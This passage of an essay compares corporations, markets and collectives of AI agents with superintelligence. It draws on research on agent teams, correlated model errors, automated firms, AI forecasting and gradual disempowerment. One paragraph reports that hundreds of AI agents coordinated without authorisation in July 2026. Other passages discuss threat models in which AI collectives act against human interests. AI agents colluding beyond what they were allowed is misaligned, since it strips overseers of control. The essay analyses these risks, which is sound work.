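Kuipers concludes that company directors may take account of staff, customers and the environment if they can justify this by the long-term interests of shareholders, although many people believe that the law requires companies to maximise profit. A company that owns a lot of farmland, for example, could defend spending money to limit climate change. Courts normally presume that directors are acting in the company's best interests, and anyone who disagrees has to prove it. Directors have to put the highest price first only once the sale of the company is inevitable. Courts have sometimes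 sided with shareholders, however. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), a Michigan court held that a business exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the directors of Craigslist, who had protected the company's culture at the expense of a shareholder, eBay.

The law therefore leaves companies free to pursue more than immediate profit, but we can't infer from this how many do. Kuipers thinks many decide strictly by profit. Profit is a good first guess at what a company will do, but the principal-agent problem suggests that even these companies fall short of maximising it, because managers also look after themselves. In Arbital's example, an executive passes up a profitable plan for fear of personal legal liability.

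How far a company or government will go in pursuit of its goals depends partly on its staff. Arbital points out that even tobacco companies are made up of people, who might object to being turned into paperclips. But Danzig quotes the sociologist Max Weber's description of an official who obeys an order while "setting aside judgments either of its rationality or morality". The history of tobacco companies supports Weber, as does that of states whose officials administered slavery and mass murder.

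Both points can be true, because people have often gone along with orders to harm strangers, but very few would help to kill themselves, their families and everyone else. Human staff therefore do little to prevent cruelty to outsiders, but are fairly good protection against human extinction. Companies and governments also need living people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. A superintelligence with no human members and no need for people would have neither of these reasons to keep humanity alive.

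Companies also have to deal with governments, public opinion and rivals of similar size. The people they deal with think as fast as their own managers, and a court can punish those managers personally. Laws that work under these conditions may not work on a machine that thinks much faster than any judge and has no executives to imprison. Kuipers imagines a company that could escape some of these limits, perhaps a financial firm with no human workers or shareholders. It could still own property and sign contracts, but nobody inside it could refuse an order.

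## Would a collective of AIs escape the limits of human organisations?

A company staffed only by AIs would have no people who might refuse an order. It would also avoid some of the limits that slow human companies down, because those limits come from human brains. Nobody can copy a good engineer, people need years to learn what their colleagues know, and a manager can read only so many reports. Genewein and colleagues list how digital minds differ from biological ones, and expect the advantages of digital minds to grow as computing becomes cheaper and faster.

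### What AIs could do that human staff can't

The first advantage is that a company could copy an AI's memory along with its code. It could start a thousand copies of its best AI engineer on Monday, stop them on Friday and resume them a year later with nothing forgotten. It would no longer have to search for trained staff or worry about losing them, though it would have to pay for the computers. But copying doesn't help the company choose the right engineer, and if the one it picks misunderstands what customers want, all the copies will too.

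Copies can also share experience directly. In a human company, each layer of management condenses what the layer below has learned. Copies of one model could avoid this if each calculated how its experience should change the numbers that make up the model, and the company applied the average change to every copy. After one day with customers, a thousand copies could in principle each benefit from a thousand days of experience. This works best if the copies stay nearly identical. Genewein and colleagues also warn that observing someone's decisions is not always enough to learn how to make them. For example, a trainee who reads that a doctor ordered a scan can't tell what about the patient prompted it.

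More computing power can also make an AI think faster. This would shorten the steps that must be done in sequence, which by Amdahl's law limit how much time a large team can save by dividing up the work. The AI would still have to wait for experiments, including large ones run entirely on computers.

Finally, an AI can have a much larger working memory than a human. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive might almost literally talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers. In a company of 200,000 people, talking to each for five minutes a week would take about 16,700 hours. A hundred copies of the AI could do that if they talked around the clock. They would then have to combine what they had heard, so this plan also depends on how well copies can share experience.

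The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence sees a possible drawback in machines' capacity to share information. People can pass on very little at a time, which forces them to form compact ideas about the world. A machine that can transmit everything may never need such ideas, and so may not learn to form them. Current models have picked up many of these ideas from human writing, but it is unclear how well they can form new ones.

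### Do groups of AI agents beat a single agent?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing a lone agent with small teams organised in four ways, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. The agents in a team either worked separately and had their answers joined together, debated as equals, worked under a coordinator, or combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. Each team had the same tools as the lone agent and roughly the same total computing budget, split among its members.

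| Task | Lone agent's success rate | Best team's success rate | Best team's organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | Coordinator |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | Debate |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | Debate |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | Coordinator and discussion |
| Planning in a building game | 57% | 35% | Coordinator and discussion |

Financial analysis is easy to share because one agent can read the news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third studies the effects on operations. But planning in the game is mostly serial. To make a stone wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, put the stones in place and crafted the wall. A coordinated team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although this information was available instantly. The team used up its budget on messages about a job that needed only one agent.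 Teams whose members worked separately did even worse, succeeding only 17% of the time.

Across all tasks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse than a lone agent on average. Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a lone agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because coordination still adds overhead and there is less room to improve. This is a rough rule at best, since debate helped slightly with office tasks, where the lone agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and a coordinator made results worse on a set of command-line tasks where the lone agent succeeded only 34% of the time. The planning tasks were both serial and above the threshold, so we can't tell which of the two made teams do worse on them.

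The fixed computing budget makes the comparison fair, but it limits what we can conclude about a superintelligence. The experiment shows when dividing a given amount of computing among several agents helps. A company with a million agents would have far more computing available than a company with one, and might finish a task sooner even if it used the same total amount.

Later experiments with fixed budgets have mostly been discouraging for teams too. *PACE* (2026), a paper on groups of language models, cites tests by Ferreira and colleagues in which 23 models often did no better by debating than by taking a majority vote. It also cites a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues in which sampling several answers and keeping the most common one matched or beat debate in 93% of settings. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in web development, the amount of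 text each agent had to process was lowest with about eight agents. With more agents, both the amount per agent and the total rose. This measures the amount of processing rather than the quality of the work, but it resembles the best team size in a human project.

Sometimes splitting a serial task does help, because current models become less reliable as their context windows fill up. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this as a trade. A fresh agent starts with a clear context, but may not receive everything it needs from the previous one. Suppose a task has 40 steps, and an agent gets each of its first 20 steps right 99% of the time but each later step only 95% of the time. Working alone, it completes the task with probability

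0.99^20 × 0.95^20 ≈ 0.29

If a second agent takes over halfway and the handover succeeds 80% of the time, the probability becomes

0.99^20 × 0.8 × 0.99^20 ≈ 0.54

With these invented figures, splitting the task helps as long as the handover works more than about 44% of the time. Splitting would not help a model that stayed reliable for all 40 steps, so some of the benefit of today's teams may disappear as individual models improve.

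### Copies share their blind spots

According to Genewein and colleagues, human groups outperform individuals mainly because many people can work at once and specialists can combine different skills. Copies of an AI can certainly work at once, but it is unclear whether a uniform group can gain much from combining its members' abilities. Most of today's AI "specialists" are the same general model with different instructions. Even among people, diversity does not automatically improve a group's performance. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, expect groups with varied perspectives to be more innovative, but call the relationship between diversity and collective intelligence highly complex.

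Copies of a model are especially weak at catching each other's mistakes. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had three copies of a model judge a teammate's hidden traits, such as its preferences. A small model was wrong 32% of the time, and all three copies were wrong together 16% of the time. A much stronger model was wrong 11% of the time, but all three copies were wrong together 9% of the time. When one copy of the stronger model was wrong, the other two were also wrong about four times in five. If the stronger model's errors had been independent across copies, all three would have been wrong together far less than 1% of the time.

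Shared errors can hurt or help a collective, depending on the task. Suppose two agents are each wrong 20% of the time. If one checks the other, so that the work fails only when both are wrong, the failure rate is 4% with independent errors and 20% with identical ones. If both agents must be right, the failure rate is 36% with independent errors and 20% with identical ones. Copies of an AI that share errors may therefore be better suited to building parts that must all be right than to checking each other's work.

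Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, though that comes from other research with different questions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how much such correlations shrink a group:

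effective size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of members and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

| Forecasters | Effective size when ρ = 0.2 | Effective size when ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.3 |

When a million forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 average their forecasts or vote, they are no more useful than 1.3 independent forecasters. This limit doesn't apply to tasks that the million could divide among themselves.

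A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting provided no way to tell which one. A company may similarly fail to recognise its best employee's suggestion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, even when different companies built them. Some of this similarity may be harmless, because when two accurate models agree on an answer marked wrong, the answer key is sometimes mistaken.

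Groups can preserve some variety by limiting what their members share. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) gave teams of AI models 11 automatically scored optimisation problems. Every single-model team scored zero on at least one problem, but a team of three different models never did. When those three models read each other's full solutions, however, their answers became more alike within one round, and on average they did worse than when they worked separately. Discussion helped on a packing problem, where a critic could easily see that a bag was overweight and say which item to remove. The evidence that mixed teams score higher is thin, because most of the measured advantage came from one problem. The results still suggest that a collective whose members share everything may lose some of the variety it needs.

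### The fully automated firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Patel imagines a Google in which AIs do all the work. Copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the software and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what the copies learn and sends out new, more specialised ones. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for the mega-Sundar alone, because a single strategic decision can be worth billions.

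The firm could also copy whole teams that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Human companies can't do this. Patel cites Gwern Branwen, who argues that the best companies fail to take over every industry because they consist of people and so can't reproduce themselves. An automated firm could start a new branch with the same staff, knowledge and culture. Successful firms would then be copied again, so firms might evolve much as organisms do.

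Such firms would probably be larger than today's. According to the economist Ronald Coase, companies exist because organising work internally is often cheaper than negotiating a new contract for every task. If copies understand each other almost perfectly, organising their work becomes cheaper still. Patel doesn't conclude that one firm must take over the whole economy, because a very large firm could lose touch with what customers want, and profits and losses provide an outside check on its plans. He is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right.

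A collective of AIs could plausibly escape human limits on hiring and growth, but the case is weaker for judgement. Thirty thousand human managers misunderstand the chief executive and pursue their own careers, but some of them also notice when he is wrong, which copies of him would be much less likely to do. Copying a successful team carries a similar risk, because its success may have depended partly on luck or on skills that suited one particular market.

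Patel claims that the principal-agent problem would disappear inside the firm, but this is true only if the copies share an aim that doesn't make them rivals. He accepts that the problem would get worse between the firm and its shareholders, who would know almost nothing about what the AIs were doing. In a footnote he suggests, much as Lawrence does, that it may be better for the AIs to keep communicating in something like words, because having to be brief forces them to turn information into insight. If so, even an automated firm would keep some of the bottlenecks that limit human ones.

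One reader objected that employees are also customers, so a firm that replaces them with AIs reduces demand in the rest of the economy. Who would benefit is a serious question, but the objection doesn't show that the firm would be less capable. The owners, the government or other AI firms could do the spending instead.

### Would an intelligence explosion be social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation. Language let people build on each other's knowledge, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. Evans et al. expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI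 agents, so that intelligence grows "like a city", and they reject the usual picture of a single mind that improves itself until it is almost godlike.

Their most surprising evidence comes from single models. They report that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which reason in writing before they answer, produce something like a debate, with questions and corrections from different viewpoints. This behaviour grew when developers rewarded models only for correct answers, without training them to debate, and strengthening it experimentally improved accuracy.

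This supports the idea that good reasoning resembles an argument between people, but it also weakens the case against a single mind, because a model that can hold the whole debate internally may not need a society of separate agents. The fixed-budget experiments, in which one agent often did as well as a team, suggest the same.

The historical argument also has a gap, because the history of human intelligence shows that social organisation is one way to become more capable but can't rule out a way that humans never had. Humans had to rely on social organisation because they couldn't redesign their own brains, but AIs might be able to redesign themselves. Genewein and colleagues think that changes to the underlying design could therefore matter much more for AIs than they have for humans since our species appeared.

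An older version of the social view relies on competition. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter argues that if many free agents compete for computing power, evolutionary pressure should produce ever more intelligent ones. He contrasts this with a world with only one individual or a tightly controlled society. Patel's firm would be tightly controlled internally, so on Hutter's account the pressure to improve would have to come from competition with other firms.

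Whether a superintelligence is one mind or many may matter less for human safety than whether its members act together against human interests. A coordinated society of AIs could be as hard to resist as a single mind. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirmed that hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated without authorisation in July 2026.

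Evans and colleagues want to govern AI societies through institutions. A court works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and they think AI agents will need similar roles and rules. They also want governments to have AIs with explicit values, such as fairness and due process, that can audit the AIs of companies and of other branches of government. This is a sensible way to supervise more agents than people could watch. But a court depends on the judge and jury noticing the attorneys' mistakes. If the same model filled every role, or if several models had learned the same mistakes, the court could follow all its rules and still miss a shared error.

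## Is the market a superintelligence?

A market can coordinate far more people than any company can, and nobody runs it. Thousands of farmers, millers, drivers and shopkeepers supply a city with bread every morning, though none has a plan for feeding the city. Danzig treats markets as artificial intelligences alongside bureaucracies and machines, and some people go further and call the market a superintelligence. Their best evidence is how well prices combine knowledge scattered among many people.

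### How prices spread knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could collect all the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of it is local and soon out of date. A shipper knows that a steamer is about to leave half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle this week. Statistics leave out such facts because a statistician has to group together things that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may determine how each thing is best used.

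Hayek's example is tin. Suppose a mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, less tin is left for everyone else, so the people who notice first bid up the price. A cannery on another continent then uses less tin or switches to a substitute. That makes the substitute more expensive, so its other users economise too. The cannery doesn't need to know why tin became scarcer. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, although perhaps only a handful know the cause.

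Hayek thought it conceivable that a single mind with all this information could have reached the same solution. In that sense, a market can reach the solution that a mind far better informed than any human would reach. But a price carries very little information. It gives the cannery a reason to save tin, while an engineer who wants to make cans out of something else needs knowledge of metals that a price doesn't provide.

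### Errors that nobody can predict

A share is worth more if the company is going to do well, so share prices are forecasts. Most people who try to beat them fail, and Yudkowsky uses this experience to convey what it would be like to deal with a superintelligence. Share prices are the main example of relative efficiency in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. For a price, it means that your best estimate of the error is zero:

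E(true value − price | everything you know) = 0

where E is the average over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely you think each one is.

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $80 or $120, with equal probability, and sells for $100. The price is certain to be wrong by $20, but you can't profit from that because you don't know in which direction. If you learned that $120 had a 70% chance, the share would be worth $108 on average, so you would buy it. Enough buyers with the same information would push the price up to $108, removing the error they knew about. The new price might still not be efficient relative to the company's accountant, who knows more than they do.

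A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but we shouldn't expect to be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. It could follow any reasoning that led us to that conclusion and correct its estimate.

Arbital's example for actions, rather than beliefs, is a chess engine. An ordinary player who sees the engine make a strange move should conclude that the move is probably good, because the engine won't make any mistake that the player could recognise. Similarly, if someone predicts that a superintelligence will pursue its goal in one way, and you can think of a better way, the prediction is probably wrong.

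Chess engines and share prices each illustrate only part of the idea of superintelligence, since a chess engine plans only within chess, while share prices provide forecasts for much of the economy but no plans. Nobody knows how to use a market to turn $100 million into the best possible design for a nuclear reactor. Investors may not even be able to fix a company whose mistakes they can see. A share price commonly jumps when a company fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that investors had known for years was bad. The mistake lasted because none of them could profit from correcting it.

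One commenter on the Arbital page objects that most arguments about AI don't need to assume such a capable machine. A machine that was better than people at some things and worse at others could already be dangerous, and the danger wouldn't change in kind once the machine was better at everything. That seems right. Relative efficiency describes what a very capable machine would be like to deal with, but we might have reason to worry long before a machine reached that point.

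### The Challenger disaster

The stock market's reaction to the breakup of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is a famous example of how quickly prices can reflect scattered knowledge. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) studied the shares of the shuttle's four main contractors.

| Company | Role | Largest fall in the first half-hour | Fall by end of day | Share of sales from NASA |
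|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | Trading halted | 11.9% | 18% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 8.5% | 3.3% | 11% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | 6.1% | 2.5% | 12% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 5.1% | 2.1% | 9% |

The explosion happened at 11:39 a.m., and the news reached traders at 11:47. So many people wanted to sell Morton Thiokol shares that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in them at 11:52. When trading resumed at 12:36, the shares were 6% below their earlier price, and they kept falling for the rest of the day. The other three companies' shares recovered more than half of their losses. In June, more than four months later, a presidential commission concluded that seals in Morton Thiokol's booster rockets had failed in the cold. The physicist Richard Feynman had demonstrated the problem in public on 11 February, two weeks after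 the shares fell.

Morton Thiokol's stock may have fallen furthest simply because the company depended most on the shuttle. James Surowiecki, who retold the story in a book, answered this objection in the comments on *Crowds and market caps* (2005). He agreed that dependence might explain part of the gap, but pointed out that the company also made airbags, salt and chemicals. Maloney and Mulherin estimate that its greater dependence on NASA would explain a fall of only about 4.5%.

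Nobody has worked out how the knowledge came to be reflected in the price. That morning, Morton Thiokol's engineers had recommended that NASA postpone the launch because of the cold, so a few people could have guessed the cause at once. Maloney and Mulherin found no record of trading by the company's insiders that day, though low-level managers and engineers did not have to report their trades. The people who sold between the explosion and the trading halt avoided combined losses of only about $114,000.

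This is a striking success, but people retell the story because the market was right, and a random choice among the four companies would have been right a quarter of the time. You couldn't have identified the company responsible from prices in the first half-hour, because the other three fell about as far as Morton Thiokol had fallen by the time its trading resumed. The engineers gave their warning before the launch, when it could have saved seven lives, but their warning affected neither the share price nor NASA's decision.

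### When prices fall by a fifth in a day

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6%. No news that day suggested that American business had lost more than a fifth of its value since Friday, so prices were probably far too high on Friday or far too low on Monday.

*Explaining What Leads Up to Stock Market Crashes* (2008) attributes crashes to imitation. Prices work well while traders judge the available information for themselves. When the information becomes too complex, more of them follow simple rules and copy each other, which creates a bubble. Eventually too few traders think differently from the rest, and the market crashes. In such a market, as in a group of AI copies, the members' errors don't cancel out.

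Defenders of market efficiency reply that a market can be efficient even if its prices don't reflect a coming crash. *The Global Financial Crisis and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* makes this case about the collapse of Lehman Brothers and other banks in 2008, while accepting that the theory has major limitations. The reply fits the definition of efficiency, since traders who saw a crash coming would sell at once and bring it forward. But it also means that a price can be efficient relative to every trader and still be disastrously wrong. A superintelligence could likewise make very large mistakes that no human could predict.

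### Can AI forecast better than crowds and markets?

A prediction market sells contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Researchers can judge AI forecasters against these prices or against superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events.

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average of

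(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes how far behind AI was until recently. In 2023, GPT-4 did not significantly beat that 50% strategy in a live tournament. On ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, leading models of 2024 scored about 0.136 on their own, against 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters.

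In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an extrapolation that AI would match superforecasters around late 2026. In July, sooner than that extrapolation suggested, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI had probably reached parity. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity means AI and superforecasters are statistically indistinguishable, not that AI is ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth.

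The evidence that AI can beat markets is weaker, and much of it comes from companies that sell AI forecasts. According to Hindustan Times, one of them, FutureSearch, had gained 6% since June on $100,000 it was betting on Kalshi, a prediction market. A developer at another, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. If every bet on Kalshi were fair, the chance of multiplying one's money that much would be at most about 1 in 55,000. If a million people tried, up to about 18 would be expected to succeed by luck, so the return alone is weak evidence of skill. Preseen's AI also came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Even so, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, describes recent tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

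Good forecasts of events don't necessarily lead to good plans, because a planner needs answers to conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts thought AI had improved since then but was still behind the top superforecasters.

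It is also unclear how much better than humans any forecaster could become. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. That might mean the remaining error is chance. The post still gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans, partly because sports are a misleading test. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so a small improvement in predicting the winner may take a lot of skill.

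If AI can reliably profit on Kalshi, Kalshi's prices are not efficient relative to AI, even if they are efficient relative to most people. The profits should shrink as more AIs trade and prices come to reflect their forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that customers of one startup already use its forecasts for trading, and that a founder of Preseen expects AI to dominate prediction markets soon. Markets dominated by AI might be more accurate on average, but also more prone to mistakes that the AIs share.

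### We have survived the market so far

One argument uses the market to question whether superintelligence is dangerous at all. It claims that markets already have the four properties that make people fear AI:

- They are superintelligent, because people who trade produce far more than people who don't.
- They improve themselves exponentially, because the world economy does.
- They are hard to align with what people want, because of monopolies, pollution and other market failures.
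- They are opaque, because nobody knows everything that goes into making even a pencil.

Humans have lived with markets for centuries, so these four properties can't be enough to make something a threat to our survival.

The logic is sound, but markets have at least the first two properties only in a weak form. Even a village could produce more by trading than people who don't trade at all, while a superintelligence must far exceed human ability at nearly everything. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so it doubles in roughly 23 years, while the traders' brains stay the same. Markets also need people to work and to buy things, which gives people a good deal of influence over them. Even so, our survival as a species doesn't mean that markets were safe for everyone, since markets in human beings sustained the slave trade for centuries.

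A different reply is that trade passes too little information between minds to combine them into a greater one. At a rough estimate, a cat's brain has 10 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and a human's has 150 trillion, so fifteen cats have about as many as one human. If the cats lived behind walls and could only trade by dropping things down a chute, they might gain from having one hunt while another explored, but they would never learn abstract mathematics.

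The example isn't quite a fair test of trade, because we don't know that fifteen cats could learn mathematics even if they shared all their thoughts. A fairer test would be a human brain cut into fifteen parts that could only trade with each other. Such a brain would surely be unable to do mathematics, since each step of a proof depends on the content of earlier steps, which a price can't convey. People in real markets are much less limited than the cats because they can also talk, publish and teach, but this means that part of what a market economy achieves is due to language and culture rather than to prices.

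### Is the fear of AI really a fear of capitalism?

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compares tech companies to the superintelligence that billionaires fear. He starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that has the job of picking strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thinks every tech startup wishes it could grow exponentially and destroy its competitors in the same way. He argues that corporations lack insight, which he describes as the ability most adults have to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea, because capitalism doesn't reward the people in charge for using it. In his view, billionaires expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because that is how they behave, and the real danger is the power of companies like Google, Facebook and Amazon.

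The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agrees that companies and superintelligences might be alike in some ways, since both could pursue one goal and ignore everything else people value. For example, Facebook's staff all know that people enjoy meeting their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. This weakens Chiang's point about insight, because a machine might understand that nobody wants a planet of strawberries and keep growing them anyway.

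Alexander's main objection is that the resemblance can't show that the fear of AI is mistaken. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, but that doesn't mean nobody will ever build one. He also points out that Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the fear before the tech industry took an interest, so it didn't come from Silicon Valley. Even if it had, the bad behaviour of people who hold a belief doesn't make the belief false. For example, the private conduct of Hollywood celebrities who campaign about global warming isn't evidence about the climate.

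Alexander is right about the logic, but some of his readers replied that Chiang was mainly writing about capitalism, and that one can worry about both capitalism and AI. University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes Chiang's later, broader view that most fears about technology are really fears about "how capitalism will use technology". That view is easier to defend because it concerns what companies would do with AI rather than what AI resembles.

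### What competition would select for

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, explores that question in a thought experiment. He assumes that engineers have solved the technical problem of giving an AI the goals they intend, so there are no accidental strawberry fields. Superintelligent machines then run companies that compete with almost no political limits. A simplified version of his equation is

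retained earnings = output − wages − payments to investors − depreciation − taxes

Companies that retain more of their earnings can invest more and grow faster. Suppose two companies of equal size both earn 10% a year on their capital. One reinvests all its earnings, while the other pays half to its owners and grows at 5%. After 50 years, the first is about ten times as large as the second.

People get income from companies through wages, payments to investors and, indirectly, taxes. Competition would favour companies that cut all three, whatever their founders wanted. The rich would be no safer than anyone else, because a company that paid its owners nothing would outgrow one that paid them. Pueyo finds some hope in this, since it gives the rich a reason to support change.

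Bostrom suggested that in an enormously rich economy even a tiny share would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that this might not help if growth was mostly in virtual goods while land and energy stayed scarce. Companies could then bid up the price of food, and people with a tiny share of total income might not be able to afford it.

The scenario is deliberately extreme. Shareholders today can replace directors who refuse to pay them, and governments can raise taxes, so people would have to lose or give up these powers before the scenario could happen. Pueyo recommends degrowth, a move to a smaller economy with more sharing. But someone who accepted his argument about competition could also favour higher taxes or stricter rules about who may own a company.

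### When the market is the cause

Pueyo moves from using the market as an analogy for superintelligence to describing a scenario in which competition between companies causes the harm. This argument doesn't depend on markets resembling superintelligent machines, so objections to the analogy don't affect it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument of this kind that doesn't depend on a sudden leap in AI or on AI seeking power. They think the economy serves people fairly well because people steer it deliberately, through boycotts, strikes and laws, and because it can't run without their work and spending. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for people's work, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People can buy a coffee because everyone from the farmer to the barista wants to be paid, and most customers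 have money because someone needs their work.

AI could weaken both forms of influence. If AI makes better and faster decisions about investment or suppliers, a company that insists on human approval will lose business to one that doesn't. People then have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes replacing them more attractive. As wages shrink, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

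Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay well off, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse one, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. People might try to prevent this through politics, but companies that gain from AI can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

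This is also a stronger answer to the argument that we have survived markets for centuries. Markets needed human workers and customers throughout that time, so we can't infer from our survival what would happen if markets no longer needed people.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that scenarios like this contain only feedback that makes things worse, while real societies also resist. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, and come into conflict. Expectations alone can change the outcome, as when a bank fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks the mere prospect of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, which might stop or redirect its development.

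He is probably right that people would resist, and slow change would give them time to do so. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they explain that it might fail partly because of timing. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and a growing economy could hide how much influence people had already lost. People would therefore have to resist while AI still depended on human work, when many of them might not yet see a reason to.

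## Why might AI improve itself faster than institutions do?

If people have to resist AI while it still depends on their work, it matters how quickly AI will improve. The main argument for very rapid progress is recursive self-improvement, in which a system uses its improved abilities to improve itself further. But organisations have worked this way for centuries. A company can spend its profits on better staff, software and methods, which help it earn profits to reinvest. No company has become superintelligent this way, so anyone who expects an AI to do so needs to explain what would be different.

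### Companies that improve their own tools

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a LessWrong post from 2012, argues that many organisations are already more intelligent than any person and work hard to become more so by buying computers, hiring analysts and funding AI research. The author counts an organisation's computers as part of it, so human brain size doesn't limit its thinking. On this view, people who fear a superintelligence with inhuman aims should also worry about organisations with such aims.

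The author judges an organisation only on the skills its goals require, so an oil company doesn't have to compose music. By that standard, a chess program is superhumanly intelligent too. But the challenge only requires companies to be good at improving themselves, and many try very hard to do so. One commenter replied that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns, and another that they rule the world anyway. Both can be true, because diminishing returns only mean that each extra unit of effort achieves less than the last. A third commenter points out that people have faced diminishing returns throughout the centuries in which they advanced the most.

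The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar challenge in two blog posts in 2008. In *Fund UberTool?*, he asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist considering an unusual business plan. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to keep the best versions to itself, use them to build better ones, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He therefore thought the investor should want a very good reason to believe UberTool had found another.

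In *Engelbart as UberTool?*, Robin Hanson described the closest real case he knew. In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in California set out to build computer tools that would make its own staff better at building such tools. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and remote shared editing. These ideas eventually spread around the world, mostly through other organisations. The laboratory lost staff and funding in the 1970s.

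Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse speeds up editing a document, but most of the work of inventing a better computer is thinking, which the mouse doesn't improve. If a new tool doubles the speed of a tenth of the job, the whole job takes only 5% less time.

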